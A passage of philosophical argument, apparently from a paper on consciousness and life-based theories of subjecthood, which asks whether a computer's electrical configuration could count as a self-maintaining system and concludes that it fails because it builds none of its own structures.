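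The contrast between stopping and decaying is less sharp than Bekkers and Ciaunica suggest, because how quickly an organism decays depends on its temperature. An embryo in liquid nitrogen hardly decays at all. They say that a grandmother in dreamless sleep is still a subject because her metabolism keeps her going, but this explanation is rather weak for a grandmother at 18°C with no blood flow. They could appeal to her past instead, since they also require a subject to have a history of bodily vulnerability and of keeping itself alive. That would distinguish the cooled patient from the server, which has no such history. But they would then need to explain why a system's past should settle whether it is a subject now.

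### A computer's electrical pattern

Schwitzgebel suggests that the self-maintaining system in a computer may be its *electrical configuration*, the whole arrangement of charges and voltages, with the hardware as its environment. Everyone discussed so far has treated the chips as the thing that needs maintaining. On this view, the computer draws power to sustain an intricate pattern that would otherwise vanish. He also mentions that his desktop checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes gets replacement parts installed by acting on him.

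The suggestion that a computer's electrical charges are the parts that think has some merit. The circuits that refresh a computer's memory work only because voltages open and close the right transistors at the right times, so one part of the electrical pattern helps to renew another. The pattern is also physical, unlike the simulated membrane in Zeleny's program, and it is precarious, since it disappears when the power goes off. If the charges do the thinking, the thinking parts are constantly renewed, and a technician who replaces a chip is only repairing their environment.

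Schwitzgebel can also cite Maturana and Varela, who say that a machine's organization does not specify the properties of its components. But the electrical pattern, like the chemicals in a flask, fails their definition because it builds none of the structures that guide it. The insulation and wiring that keep the charges in place came from a factory, whereas a cell builds its own membrane and the enzymes that direct its reactions. In Nave's terms, nearly all the constraints lie outside the system.

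If a theorist decided that this doesn't matter, every computer that is switched on would meet the requirement, even one that only runs a clock. The requirement would then amount to little more than needing energy, which is Boden's weakest sense of metabolism. To avoid that result, a life-based theorist has to insist that a system build at least some of the structures that hold it together. A computer's electrical pattern fails that condition, but an ECMO patient meets it, and so does a single neuron in a dish.
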